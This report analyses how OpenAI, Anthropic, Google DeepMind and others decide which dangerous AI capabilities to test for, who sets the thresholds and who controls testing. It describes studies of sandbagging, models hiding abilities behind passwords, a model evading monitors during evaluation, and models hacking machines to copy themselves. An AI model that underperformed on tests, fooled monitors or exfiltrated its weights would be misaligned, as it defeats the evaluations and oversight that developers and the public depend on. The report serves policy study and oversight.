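# Who decides what dangerous capabilities an AI lab is permitted to look for

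## What a dangerous-capability test is and where decisions about it are made

Companies that build advanced AI models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, test them for abilities that could cause severe harm, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon or breaking into computer systems. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do such things, regardless of its intended use. Developers usually run these evaluations themselves, before release and sometimes during training, so their own staff make most of the scope decisions, meaning which dangers to test for, how hard, on which model and when.

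Testing is necessary because most of these abilities emerge in training without anyone designing or predicting them, and some are harmful. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), whose co-authors included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, argued for a new class of tests for this reason. It distinguished what a model can do (its capabilities) from what it tends to do (its propensities), and listed nine dangerous capabilities, from cyber-offence and weapons acquisition to political strategy. As a rule of thumb, it proposed treating a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its own goals turn out badly.

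### Three examples: biology, deception and self-exfiltration

Tests for biological danger usually measure uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task. Holden Karnofsky, in a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, described the ideal experiment. Determined people with no relevant training would try to produce and release a weapon with the model's help, and a control group would try with only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers use substitutes, and the cheaper ones measure uplift less directly.

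A laboratory trial with safer materials comes closest to testing whether AI helps novices make a dangerous virus. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and gave them 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work through tasks that model the making of a virus. All of them could use the internet, and about half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous requests) switched off. The trial needed a laboratory at biosafety level 2, an ethics board's approval and advisers in virology and national security. Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it.

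Computer-based studies cost far less than laboratory trials. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used 57 novices, who answered written and multiple-choice questions or did coding tasks. Written tests can give quite different results from laboratory ones. In the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of government testing, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. This does not contradict the laboratory trial, which used different models and tasks, but a company's measure of capability may well depend on which kind of test it picks.

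Deception can be tested as a capability or as a propensity. A capability test checks whether a model can construct a believable lie and keep track of what it must withhold. A propensity test checks whether it deceives when it has a reason to. *Propensities Please* (2026) describes a propensity test. The researchers give a model harmless questions, sometimes alone and sometimes under a notice that labels them a dangerous-capability evaluation. They count only questions that the same model answered correctly without the notice, so a drop in score suggests the model is withholding answers it knows. The test needs no laboratory or weapons experts, but it does need people who can train the model further, because the researchers use invented documents to strengthen its belief that the notice is true. The model is instructed to underperform covertly on such tests, so a drop doesn't show whether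 it would do so unprompted.

Self-exfiltration means a model copying itself, or its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), out of its developer's control. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested much of the skill involved. The researchers put a model on one machine in an isolated network and told the model to break into a deliberately vulnerable second machine, copy a complete AI system onto it and start that system. A run counted as a success only if the copy answered requests. Excluding runs in which the model refused, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) succeeded 6% of the time, Opus 4.5 (November 2025) 16% and Opus 4.6 (February 2026) 81%. OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded 0% of the time and GPT-5.4 33%.

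Because the model acts on instructions, this tests its capability, not its propensity to try unasked. The work requires security engineers and servers with powerful chips. Outsiders can use Claude and GPT only through an interface, without access to their weights, so in these runs the models copied the weights of Qwen, which anyone can download. Only Anthropic, or someone it lets in, can test whether Claude could get its own weights out of Anthropic's systems.

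### Thresholds and if-then commitments

A test result changes nothing unless someone has decided in advance what to do about it. Companies usually do this by setting a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous ability at which their policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets one at the point where a model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper named the promise attached to such a threshold an "if-then commitment", meaning that if a model has the ability, the company must have specified safeguards in place and will delay release or development until it does.

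The idea of building a whole company policy out of such promises dates from 2023. *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, published that September by the non-profit METR, then called ARC Evals, lists five things a company should state: the capability limits beyond which its protections would no longer be enough, the protections themselves, how it will test its models, what it will do if a model passes the limits, and how others can hold it to account. METR worked through two examples, biological weapons and "autonomous replication and adaptation", a model's ability to acquire resources and make copies of itself. Part of the appeal was political, because people who expected danger soon and people who thought the worry premature could agree on the same promise, which would bind only if the danger appeared. METR also warned that voluntary promises would not be enough.

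Anthropic published the first such policy, or safety framework, in the same month. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to write their own. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published by December 2025, nine of them with capability thresholds. Laws in California, New York and the European Union later drew partly on these documents, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* by GovAI, a research centre on AI governance.

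The promises have loosened in at least one important case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The third version, from February 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and the company states that it cannot promise to follow those recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if one careful developer paused, the least careful would set the pace. In 2023, METR had allowed for a similar exception, provided that a company using it said openly that its work was no longer safe.

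Thresholds still trigger requirements elsewhere. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that an upcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. At that level, the company's framework requires safeguards even during development.

### Why a negative result is weaker than a positive one

A test can show that a model is able to do a task, but a failure shows only that the model couldn't do it with the instructions, tools and number of attempts it was given. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) therefore argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can establish a lower bound on a model's capabilities but not an upper bound. In their example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a certain class of software flaw in one benchmark. After another team built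 better scaffolding (software that lets a model use tools and work in steps), the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when given several attempts.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompting, tools, repeated attempts or further training. Only seven of the twelve frameworks that METR compared include a commitment to it. Even a company that makes the commitment can fall short. Anthropic (2026) records in its policy's change log that some of its evaluations before October 2024 lacked basic techniques such as letting the model reason step by step, though it judged the risk of seriously underestimating the model's abilities to be low.

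The biology trial also had too little statistical power to rule out uplift. It found no significant benefit from AI, but so few people in either group finished that, by Hong and colleagues' own calculation, it had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their later analysis, which pooled all the tasks, put the likely effect at about a 1.4-fold improvement, with a plausible range from a modest handicap to a 2.6-fold improvement.

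A model might also fail on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. This matters most for dangerous-capability tests, because a high score can lead to restrictions on the model. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes models that researchers built to hide their abilities unless given a password, to see whether a separate team could tell them from ordinary models. The UK AI Security Institute found that models can underperform when told to, sometimes subtly enough to fool automated monitors, but it had not caught one doing so on its own.

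Positive results can mislead as well. A model may have memorised a similar problem, and the machines that Air and colleagues set up for attack each had a single flaw and no defences. Still, a tester can check a success by repeating it under harder conditions, whereas no fixed number of failures proves that a model lacks a capability. A company therefore needs a negative result to support a rule-out, a judgement backed by evidence that the model has not reached the threshold. Simple tests used to be enough, since a model that could not answer textbook questions was unlikely to guide a weapons maker. Models now beat PhD-level biologists on many such questions, so these tests mostly no longer suffice. In February 2026 Anthropic wrote that ruling out its threshold for automated AI research required assessments "more subjective than we would like", which makes it matter more who does the assessing.

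### The six decisions behind a test

Before a test can affect anything, someone has to put the danger on the list of capabilities to test for, define the threshold, fund the test, permit it to run, judge the result and disclose it. A test for self-exfiltration, for example, can be lost at any of these steps without anyone forbidding it.

The list has already changed. Replication was one of METR's two founding examples, and Anthropic's first framework made it a trigger for stronger safeguards. As Air and colleagues recount, Anthropic downgraded it to a "checkpoint" in 2024 and dropped it from the relevant thresholds in 2026, while OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* placed it among the dangers that the company studies but does not use to hold back a release. Both companies can still test for replication, and both still address loss of control more broadly. But an employee who wants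 to run the test can no longer cite a replication threshold that requires it.

If the company keeps the danger on its list, the result depends on where it sets the threshold. In the same experiments, one version of Qwen gained full control of the target machine in 64% of runs and produced a working copy of itself in 19%. This model would be well advanced toward a threshold set at breaking in, but not toward one set at reliable copying. If the company instead set the threshold at survival on the open internet while people tried to shut the copies down, which the experiments did not test, it could truthfully report that no model had reached it.

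Money and staff also affect which tests a lab runs. Air and colleagues ran more than a thousand experiments. A developer testing its own weights would also need a secure replica of its own systems, and the security engineers who could build one have other work. A manager with room for one large test before a launch might reasonably choose biology and leave self-exfiltration for the next model. Even a short delay could matter, because the jump from 16% to 81% between two versions of Claude took about three months.

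Testers also need permission, because the test itself is risky. Shevlane and colleagues warned that a badly managed test of self-proliferation could end in actual proliferation. A security team may reasonably ask for more isolation or object to the use of a reduced-safeguard model, a version with its refusals or filters weakened so that testers can see its full ability. But without such a model, refusals interfere with testing. GPT-5.4, for example, refused to take part in 46 of 82 runs. Sensible objections can still delay approval until after the launch, too late for the test to inform the decision to launch.

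Those refusals also leave room for judgment in interpreting a result. GPT-5.4 succeeded 12 times, which is 33% of the runs in which it tried and 15% of all runs. The higher figure better indicates what the model can do once someone has removed its refusals, while the lower one describes the model as customers use it. A reviewer who wanted reassurance could choose the lower figure, add that the target was unrealistically easy, and conclude that the model was still some way from the threshold.

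The last decision is what to disclose, and there are legitimate reasons to limit disclosure. Shevlane and colleagues pointed out that published results can show attackers what is possible and tip off competitors, and the UK AI Security Institute withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. A company can go further and omit the self-exfiltration test from its published account. Readers then cannot tell whether the model failed, passed, or never took the test, and an outsider who thinks the danger should go back on the list has no result to cite.

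## How companies choose the list of dangers they test for

OpenAI sets out its rules for deciding which dangers to test for in its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), now in its second version. The framework covers only risks of "severe harm", which the company defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. To identify these risks, OpenAI draws on its own research and on advice from academics, outside experts, an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum and the US government. If it concludes that a capability poses a real risk of severe harm, it "may decide", but is not required, to make it a Tracked Category or a Research Category. OpenAI measures Tracked Categories at each covered deployment, and studies Research Categories without a duty to measure them each time.

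### The five criteria and what follows from them

OpenAI treats a capability as a Tracked Category if the risk it creates meets five criteria, which the company based partly on Meta's framework:

- Plausible: OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI "can construct or adopt" tests of capabilities that closely track the potential for that harm.
- Severe: at least one plausible scenario reaches the company's bar for severe harm.
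- Net new: the same people could not already cause this harm, at this scale or cost, with the tools of about 2021 and no frontier AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or no feasible remedy could prevent it.

Biological weapons meet all five criteria fairly easily. An engineered epidemic could kill thousands, biologists can write test questions about each stage of making a weapon, most people could not have made one with the tools of 2021, and nobody can recall a virus after its release.

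The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. Each has two thresholds. A model reaches "High" when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, and "Critical" when it introduces a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a High model can help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. A Critical model can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can use connected laboratory tools to make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention.

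OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a model that reaches the High threshold, and also during development if the model reaches Critical. The framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. The requirements at High also depend on the category. For cybersecurity, they include protection against misalignment (a model acting on goals its developers did not intend) when OpenAI uses the model widely inside the company, while for self-improvement they include only security controls. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, expressed concern that only the cybersecurity category triggered such misalignment safeguards.

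OpenAI must also test for the dangers it tracks. Before each covered deployment, it runs automated tests with scores fixed in advance that indicate when a model may have reached a threshold. Covered deployments include every frontier model the company plans to release, and any agent, even one used only internally, that substantially advances the frontier. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a group of company leaders that oversees the framework and can ask for more expensive work such as a laboratory study. OpenAI says it runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses on safety grounds, with the best tools available. For major deployments, it promises to publish the scope of testing and the evaluations in each Tracked Category, with redactions where necessary.

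A danger on the list may not get its own test. OpenAI prioritizes biological evaluations and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category, because it considers biological threats potentially more severe. A model that is unusually capable in chemistry could therefore score low on the tests that decide its level.

For a Research Category, OpenAI promises to work out how the harm could happen, invest in better measurement and share summaries of its findings "where feasible", but it does not promise to test any particular model. The Safety Advisory Group receives periodic reviews and decides whether to recommend a change. The framework gives a potential response for each category.

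| Research Category | What it covers | OpenAI's potential response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-range Autonomy | Carrying out a long series of harmful actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction | Require a report on safeguards against misalignment if the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category |
| Sandbagging | Performing significantly differently on safety or capability tests than in real conditions | Find an elicitation method that overcomes it, or assume a cautious upper bound on ability |
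| Autonomous Replication and Adaptation | Surviving, copying itself, resisting shutdown and gathering resources, to the point of severe harm, without using abilities that a Tracked Category covers | Make it a Tracked Category |
| Undermining Safeguards | Deceiving overseers, colluding with monitoring models or sabotaging protections | If the model is High or Critical in any Tracked Category, require safeguards that hold up despite this behaviour |
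| Nuclear and Radiological | Helping someone create a radiological threat, or develop a nuclear one undetected | Strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government |

In the experiments by Air and colleagues, models spread an AI system by breaking into another machine. That relies on hacking, a tracked ability, so it appears to fall outside the definition of replication and count under cybersecurity instead. But the cybersecurity thresholds concern the strength of an attack, not whether a model can make a working copy of itself. A model that could exfiltrate its own weights through an ordinary security flaw might fit neither category well.

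OpenAI's 2026 findings about its Astra model show how much a danger's status can matter. In August, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that once the company could not rule out the Critical level for cybersecurity, it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use of the model as an agent. A month later, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected when researchers pushed it to evade the company's monitors.

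Sandbagging is only a Research Category, but OpenAI tested for it and reported the result in the card's opening overview. It wrote that it takes the trend seriously and is still investigating. It had reasons to respond more mildly than in the cyber case, since the result came mostly from tests in which researchers instructed the model to evade monitoring, and Astra broke safety restrictions less often overall than its predecessor. But the framework also sets no level of sandbagging at which OpenAI must delay a release, so the company had far more freedom to decide how to respond.

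### Must a danger be measurable before a company tracks it?

The "measurable" criterion can discourage work on dangers that nobody yet knows how to test for. Without a good test, a danger does not become a Tracked Category, so no launch depends on testing for it, which weakens the case for paying someone to build the test. Suppose a security engineer at OpenAI wants to build a replica of the company's systems and see whether a model can get its weights out. The engineer can cite only a general promise of research, while a colleague who needs money for a biology test can point to an obligation that OpenAI has to meet before its next release.

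Read literally, the criterion is less strict than this suggests. It requires only that OpenAI *can* construct a suitable test, so a danger could meet it before anyone had built one. In practice the company seems to apply a higher standard. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes Tracked Categories as areas with "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", and the framework explains that replication and long-range autonomy are not Tracked because the threat models, the accounts of how harm would come about, are not mature enough. Replication is arguably measurable, since researchers have already tested much of the skill involved, but its evaluations are harder to call mature because success against an undefended machine in a laboratory does not closely track the potential for severe harm.

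OpenAI argues that nobody can fully study the danger of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting, because much of the expertise is classified. It also cites physical barriers, such as the difficulty of obtaining fissile material, but that is an argument about plausibility. If classification were the only obstacle, the criterion would keep one of the worst imaginable harms off the tracked list because the company lacked the clearance to measure it.

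Still, there is a good case for the criterion. A threshold can stop a release or even halt development, so someone must be able to tell when a model has crossed it. If OpenAI tracked replication without a credible test, the Safety Advisory Group would have to hold models back on suspicion or clear them on weak evidence. With a launch waiting, it would probably clear them, and the public would wrongly believe that OpenAI had checked for the danger. A poor test could be worse than openly admitting that no good one exists. In the Research Categories, OpenAI admits this and promises to develop measurements. Its stated response for replication is to move it onto the tracked list.

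This defence would be stronger if OpenAI applied the criterion consistently. In self-improvement, a model is rated High if its effect equals giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. One way to reach Critical is to produce a generational improvement in models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and to keep up that pace for several months. OpenAI calls this a lagging indicator, because the acceleration would be well under way before it could be confirmed. Both thresholds are hard to measure, yet the company tracks self-improvement, presumably because the stakes are so high. The lack of a mature test is therefore a weak reason, on its own, to leave replication untracked.

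The promise of research is also loose, because the framework sets no deadline for a working test in a Research Category and no minimum budget for building one. OpenAI could leave replication there for years without breaking its policy. A deadline for even a crude first test would give the engineer something to cite without requiring the company to pretend it already had a usable threshold.

### What OpenAI added and removed in its second version

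OpenAI's original framework, from December 2023, tracked four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and "model autonomy". In April 2025, OpenAI split up model autonomy. It made self-improvement a Tracked Category, reasoning that a rapid acceleration in AI capabilities would be a distinct, new and possibly irremediable risk that needed different tests. It made long-range autonomy and replication Research Categories. The change demoted self-exfiltration, a model's ability to get itself out past the company's existing security. The 2023 framework rated a model with this ability Critical for autonomy, but the 2025 version does not name the ability in any threshold.

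OpenAI also moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to the Research Categories, and it dropped the "low" and "medium" risk levels for all dangers, explaining that they had played no part in its decisions. It added sandbagging and undermining safeguards to the framework as named Research Categories. The change therefore gave people at OpenAI a clearer mandate to study deception but a weaker one to test for self-exfiltration.

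OpenAI removed persuasion from the framework altogether. It said the main reasons were that the risks did not fit its definition of severe harm and that many of them needed society-wide solutions. It said it would handle persuasion through its rules for how models behave, limits on the use of its products for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse such as covert influence operations.

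The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, rejected this argument by pointing to the 2023 threshold for Critical risk, which described a model able to convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own interest. Thezvi argued that society could not cope with such a model even with advance warning, and that a preparedness framework exists to track risks long before they become problems. This is a strong objection to the claim that persuasion belongs elsewhere. Ordinary political advertising may well be a matter for product rules, but a model that could talk almost anyone into almost anything could plausibly cause harm on the scale that OpenAI calls severe. It is uncertain whether a model could ever do this, and without regular measurement OpenAI would find it harder to notice one getting close.

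OpenAI now lists manipulation in a different document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it published in May 2026 to meet legal requirements. The document's four categories are harmful manipulation, loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons. It sets a much lower bar for harm than the Preparedness Framework, and includes a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars in damage. OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

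Manipulation is back on a list, but the document does not restore a threshold for it or define any levels of capability. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may suit this danger better than evaluation beforehand. That is reasonable for influence campaigns, which depend on who uses the model and how, but the company cannot use monitoring to learn how persuasive its next model will be before people start using it.

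The newer framework describes loss of control in more detail, with three tiers that combine skill, autonomy and deception. A model in the middle tier matches a human expert on complex, sustained projects and can reliably evade detection across many kinds of evaluation. A model in the top tier can also gather resources and expand its capacity while people actively try to stop it. That comes close to self-replication, but OpenAI calls these tiers "exploratory", except where they concern self-improvement, and warns that they may change substantially.

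On August 18, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework after the Astra finding and after another unreleased OpenAI model breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI promised the same day to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across training and deployment, but did not say which dangers it would add or remove.

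OpenAI does not appear to have released a new version of the framework by early December. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on September 1, concluded that the model had reached Critical as version 2 defines it. In April 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, so the model seems to have reached that level before the update. Deception and replication remain Research Categories.

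### How the other companies' lists differ

Anthropic organises its list around four thresholds but publishes no criteria for inclusion comparable to OpenAI's five. Instead, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company's risk reports, published every three to six months, to explain how it chose which catastrophic risks to assess. The reports must cover at least the dangers behind the four thresholds.

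Two of the thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers help with known weapons for people with basic technical training. The higher one covers new weapons, and a model reaches it if it could replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic has in mind weapons that could do at least as much damage as COVID-19. It compares the model with a world that has only the best AI of 2023, while OpenAI's biological threshold uses the tools of 2021 as its baseline. Fixing the date makes sense because, if the companies compared each model with whatever was already available, every release would raise the baseline, and many small steps could add up to a large danger without any one model appearing to add much.

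Another threshold covers misaligned AI in high-stakes settings. A model reaches this threshold when people rely on it heavily and it has both wide access to sensitive assets and enough capacity for independent action and "subterfuge" that it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely. Deception therefore counts toward a formal threshold at Anthropic, while OpenAI's Preparedness Framework places it in the Research Categories. Anthropic previously tied its main duty to make a case about misalignment to a model's ability to automate AI research. Under the current policy, a model can trigger that duty earlier if the way people use it makes sabotage plausible.

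The last threshold, for automated research, has changed more than once. In March 2025, Anthropic split it into two levels, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level AI researcher and one for dramatically accelerating progress. The current policy has a single, higher threshold. A model meets this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at up to about five times the cost, or if AI's contribution plausibly doubles the pace of progress.

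In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that "doubling" refers to the progress of AI as a whole, not to researchers' productivity. In its example, if more computing power and better algorithms normally produce a combined 9-fold gain in a year, doubling the pace would produce two years' gains in one, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily achieve that, so the clarified threshold could be considerably harder to reach than one based on productivity. Anthropic said that the wording did not significantly change the policy's substance.

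Anthropic's list has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, the danger that led OpenAI to pause work on Astra. According to the critical review *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, Anthropic said only that cyber capabilities required "significant investigation" in its October 2024 policy. The review also pointed out that the policy no longer covered containing models, only security, so it addressed the theft of a model's weights but included almost nothing about a model taking them out itself. Anthropic can still test whether models can carry out cyberattacks or take out their own weights, and a cyberattack by a misaligned model could count as sabotage under its current policy. But a model would not cross any threshold just by being exceptionally good at hacking for a human user.

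Anthropic's thresholds also leave out nuclear and radiological weapons, although the March 2025 version had a single threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In version 3.3, from May 2026, Anthropic revised the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons "to better track the threat model of concern".

Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI made different choices in their 2025 frameworks. Companies revise these documents often (Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026), so this comparison holds only for the dates given. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework set levels for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, AI research and harmful manipulation. The company added manipulation five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion, which suggests that a company can choose to measure manipulation before release. The framework also had exploratory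 levels for the situational awareness and stealth that a model would need to undermine human control.

Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had a level for models that could acquire resources and run copies of themselves. The company removed that level in February 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have now each dropped a threshold for self-replication.

Meta's framework of February 2025 was the narrowest, covering only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. xAI's, from August 2025, included loss of control but relied heavily on measures of how a model behaves. For biological weapons, the company aimed for a model that answered fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions. For deception, it accepted a model that lied less than half the time on MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model contradicts its own beliefs under pressure. A low answer rate is useful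 evidence about a model's refusals, but it does not show what someone could do with the model after getting past them.

| Company and date of framework | Biological uplift | Deception | Self-exfiltration |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Tracked, with High and Critical thresholds | Research Categories (Sandbagging, Undermining Safeguards) | No threshold by name; replication is a Research Category |
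| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Three tiers | Part of the exploratory tiers for loss of control | Not named, but the top exploratory tier includes expanding capacity against countermeasures |
| Anthropic, version 3.4, July 2026 | Two thresholds, for known and new weapons | Part of the threshold for high-stakes misalignment | No threshold of its own |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Has a threshold | Exploratory levels for stealth and situational awareness | No threshold of its own |
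| Meta, February 2025 | Has thresholds | Not listed | Not listed |
| xAI, August 2025 | Limit on answers to restricted questions | Limit on the rate of lying | No threshold of its own |

All five companies list biological weapons, but none gives self-exfiltration its own threshold. Several of the companies treat loss of control as potentially catastrophic, so severity does not fully explain the difference. Biological weapons are also easier to test for, because outside experts can describe the steps to making one and testers can measure uplift against a control group. Whether a model can exfiltrate itself depends partly on the company's own defences, which makes it difficult to write a threshold that refers to the model alone.

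### What a list leaves undecided

Setting a threshold doesn't determine which tests a company will run. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet give "highly specific advance detail" on which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore recommends that developers across the industry make a strong argument that the risk is low, without specifying what evidence the argument should rest on.

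This approach avoids the main problem with OpenAI's "measurable" criterion, since Anthropic can list a danger before anyone has a mature test for it. It also helps when tests quickly become too easy. If the policy had named a particular set of biology questions in 2023, Anthropic would by now have to run a test that every new model passes, and amend the policy each time it found a better one. For misalignment, Anthropic expects early arguments to be fairly simple and to rely on the limits of what models can do. It expects to need more demanding evidence as those limits disappear.

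Ease of measurement still affects what Anthropic tests. Its threshold for automated research lists energy, robotics, weapons development and AI itself as fields in which fast progress could threaten international security. For now the company evaluates only AI research, partly because it finds this field easier to assess. It also argues that automated AI research could by itself quickly bring on the other dangers, which is a sound reason to start there. But a model could become dangerously good at weapons development while Anthropic was testing only its skill in AI research for this threshold.

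Anthropic also concedes another drawback of this flexibility, which is that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. An employee who believes that the company has chosen too easy a test for deception cannot show that it broke a rule, because the policy does not name a harder test. The employee has to persuade whoever approves the assessment that the evidence is too weak. In the long term, Anthropic would prefer that third parties decide which developers must make the arguments in these assessments and whether those arguments are good enough.

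## Who holds authority over testing inside each company

At Anthropic, that employee would have to persuade the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. At OpenAI, the chief executive also has the final say, after advice from the Safety Advisory Group. Both companies have written in some detail about who may approve a release but much less about who may order a test, and neither framework has a rule about who may refuse or cancel a test.

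That gap matters because people who can block a release need evidence to act on. A director who would block any model that can copy out its own weights has no grounds to object if nobody tested for that ability.

### OpenAI's advisory group and chief executive

Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, "our team" develops or adopts the evaluations for each Tracked Category. Much of this work belonged to the Preparedness team, which the company has since reorganised. The Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models and, in effect, the capability thresholds that come with them. It also makes the final decision when it is unclear whether the framework covers a model. This gives it considerable power over testing, since models outside the framework do not have to go through the tests.

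The group could use its control over threat models to widen what evaluators look for within a category. For example, OpenAI's description of Critical cyber risk already mentions attacks on the company's own infrastructure. The group could approve a more specific threat model in which an AI system breaks into OpenAI's servers to take its own weights, which would give evaluators a reason to build a test for it. The group cannot add a new Tracked Category by itself, because the company's leadership decides on changes to the framework.

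The group receives the automated test results in a Capabilities Report. It can conclude that the model has or has not crossed a threshold, or recommend a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or an outside evaluation. The preset scores do not settle the decision, because the group also weighs other evidence, including how sound the tests were. It can therefore treat a model as High despite a low score on a weak test, but it can also explain away a high score.

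It is unclear whether the group can require a deep dive. OpenAI defines deep dives to include any activity the group requests, and the group decides when to request one for a model that may be nearing Critical. But OpenAI also lists deep dives among the group's recommendations, all of which go to the leadership for a final decision. Evaluators would presumably carry out most requests without argument. If a laboratory study threatened to delay a launch by two months, though, the chief executive could apparently decline it without breaking the framework.

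Appendix B of the framework gives most of the formal power to the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates. This "OpenAI Leadership" appoints the group's members for renewable one-year terms and chooses the chair, who makes any final decisions the group needs. OpenAI wants the chair to rotate and the membership to include new people. But a member who keeps asking for expensive tests can stay in the group only if reappointed by the executive whose launches those tests delay.

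OpenAI's leadership makes all final decisions, including whether to launch and whether to accept any remaining risk, and provides the resources to carry out the framework. It can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no power to "filibuster". This is sensible because a committee that could block a decision by failing to reach one might delay an urgent fix. Other employees may request a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information, but if the chief executive decides without the group, there may be no recommendation to summarise.

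OpenAI can also ask the group to process a report urgently under a fast-track procedure. It reserves this for rare cases in which a risk of severe harm develops quickly, for example because people's understanding of a model's safety has changed. The chair should also coordinate with leadership on any immediate response.

The board of directors is above the chief executive, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and require reports and information from the leadership. The board may reverse a decision or order a different course of action. Appendix B provides for the committee to have "visibility into processes", but it contains no specific duty to notify the committee when the chief executive rejects the group's advice or decides without it, so the committee may have to ask.

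### Anthropic's executives, board and Trust

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which the company still listed as current on December 2, 2026, organises these decisions around the Risk Report. The company's subject-matter experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues comment on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether any plans that depend on it can go ahead. After approving the report, they must promptly share it, their decision and the internal comments with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that Anthropic created to hold it to its mission.

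The board and the Trust must approve the report only when "marginal risk" plays a major role in the decision to go ahead. A marginal-risk argument compares a model's danger with the danger that other companies' models already pose. Suppose tests showed that a new model could help novices make a biological weapon, and Anthropic wanted to continue because a competitor's model offered the same help. The executives could not approve that alone. If the tests found no such ability, the executives could approve the report alone even if the tests were too easy, so the board and the Trust have no guaranteed vote on whether Anthropic looked hard enough.

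Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer proposes changes to the policy, interprets it, approves relevant development and deployment decisions, and monitors whether the work has enough resources. Under version 2.2, from May 2025, the officer also had an explicit power to order more testing. That version required a comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute, which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements had accumulated, since the last one. The officer could order an assessment even if neither condition applied. The current list of duties does not include this power, although an officer could probably claim it as part of overseeing the policy.

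Anthropic's board approves changes to the policy, and so to the thresholds, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose them. The board is less involved in the tests themselves. In October 2024, Anthropic stopped specifying its evaluations in advance, explaining that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. This is reasonable, but the company did not then require anyone to tell the board when a test is dropped.

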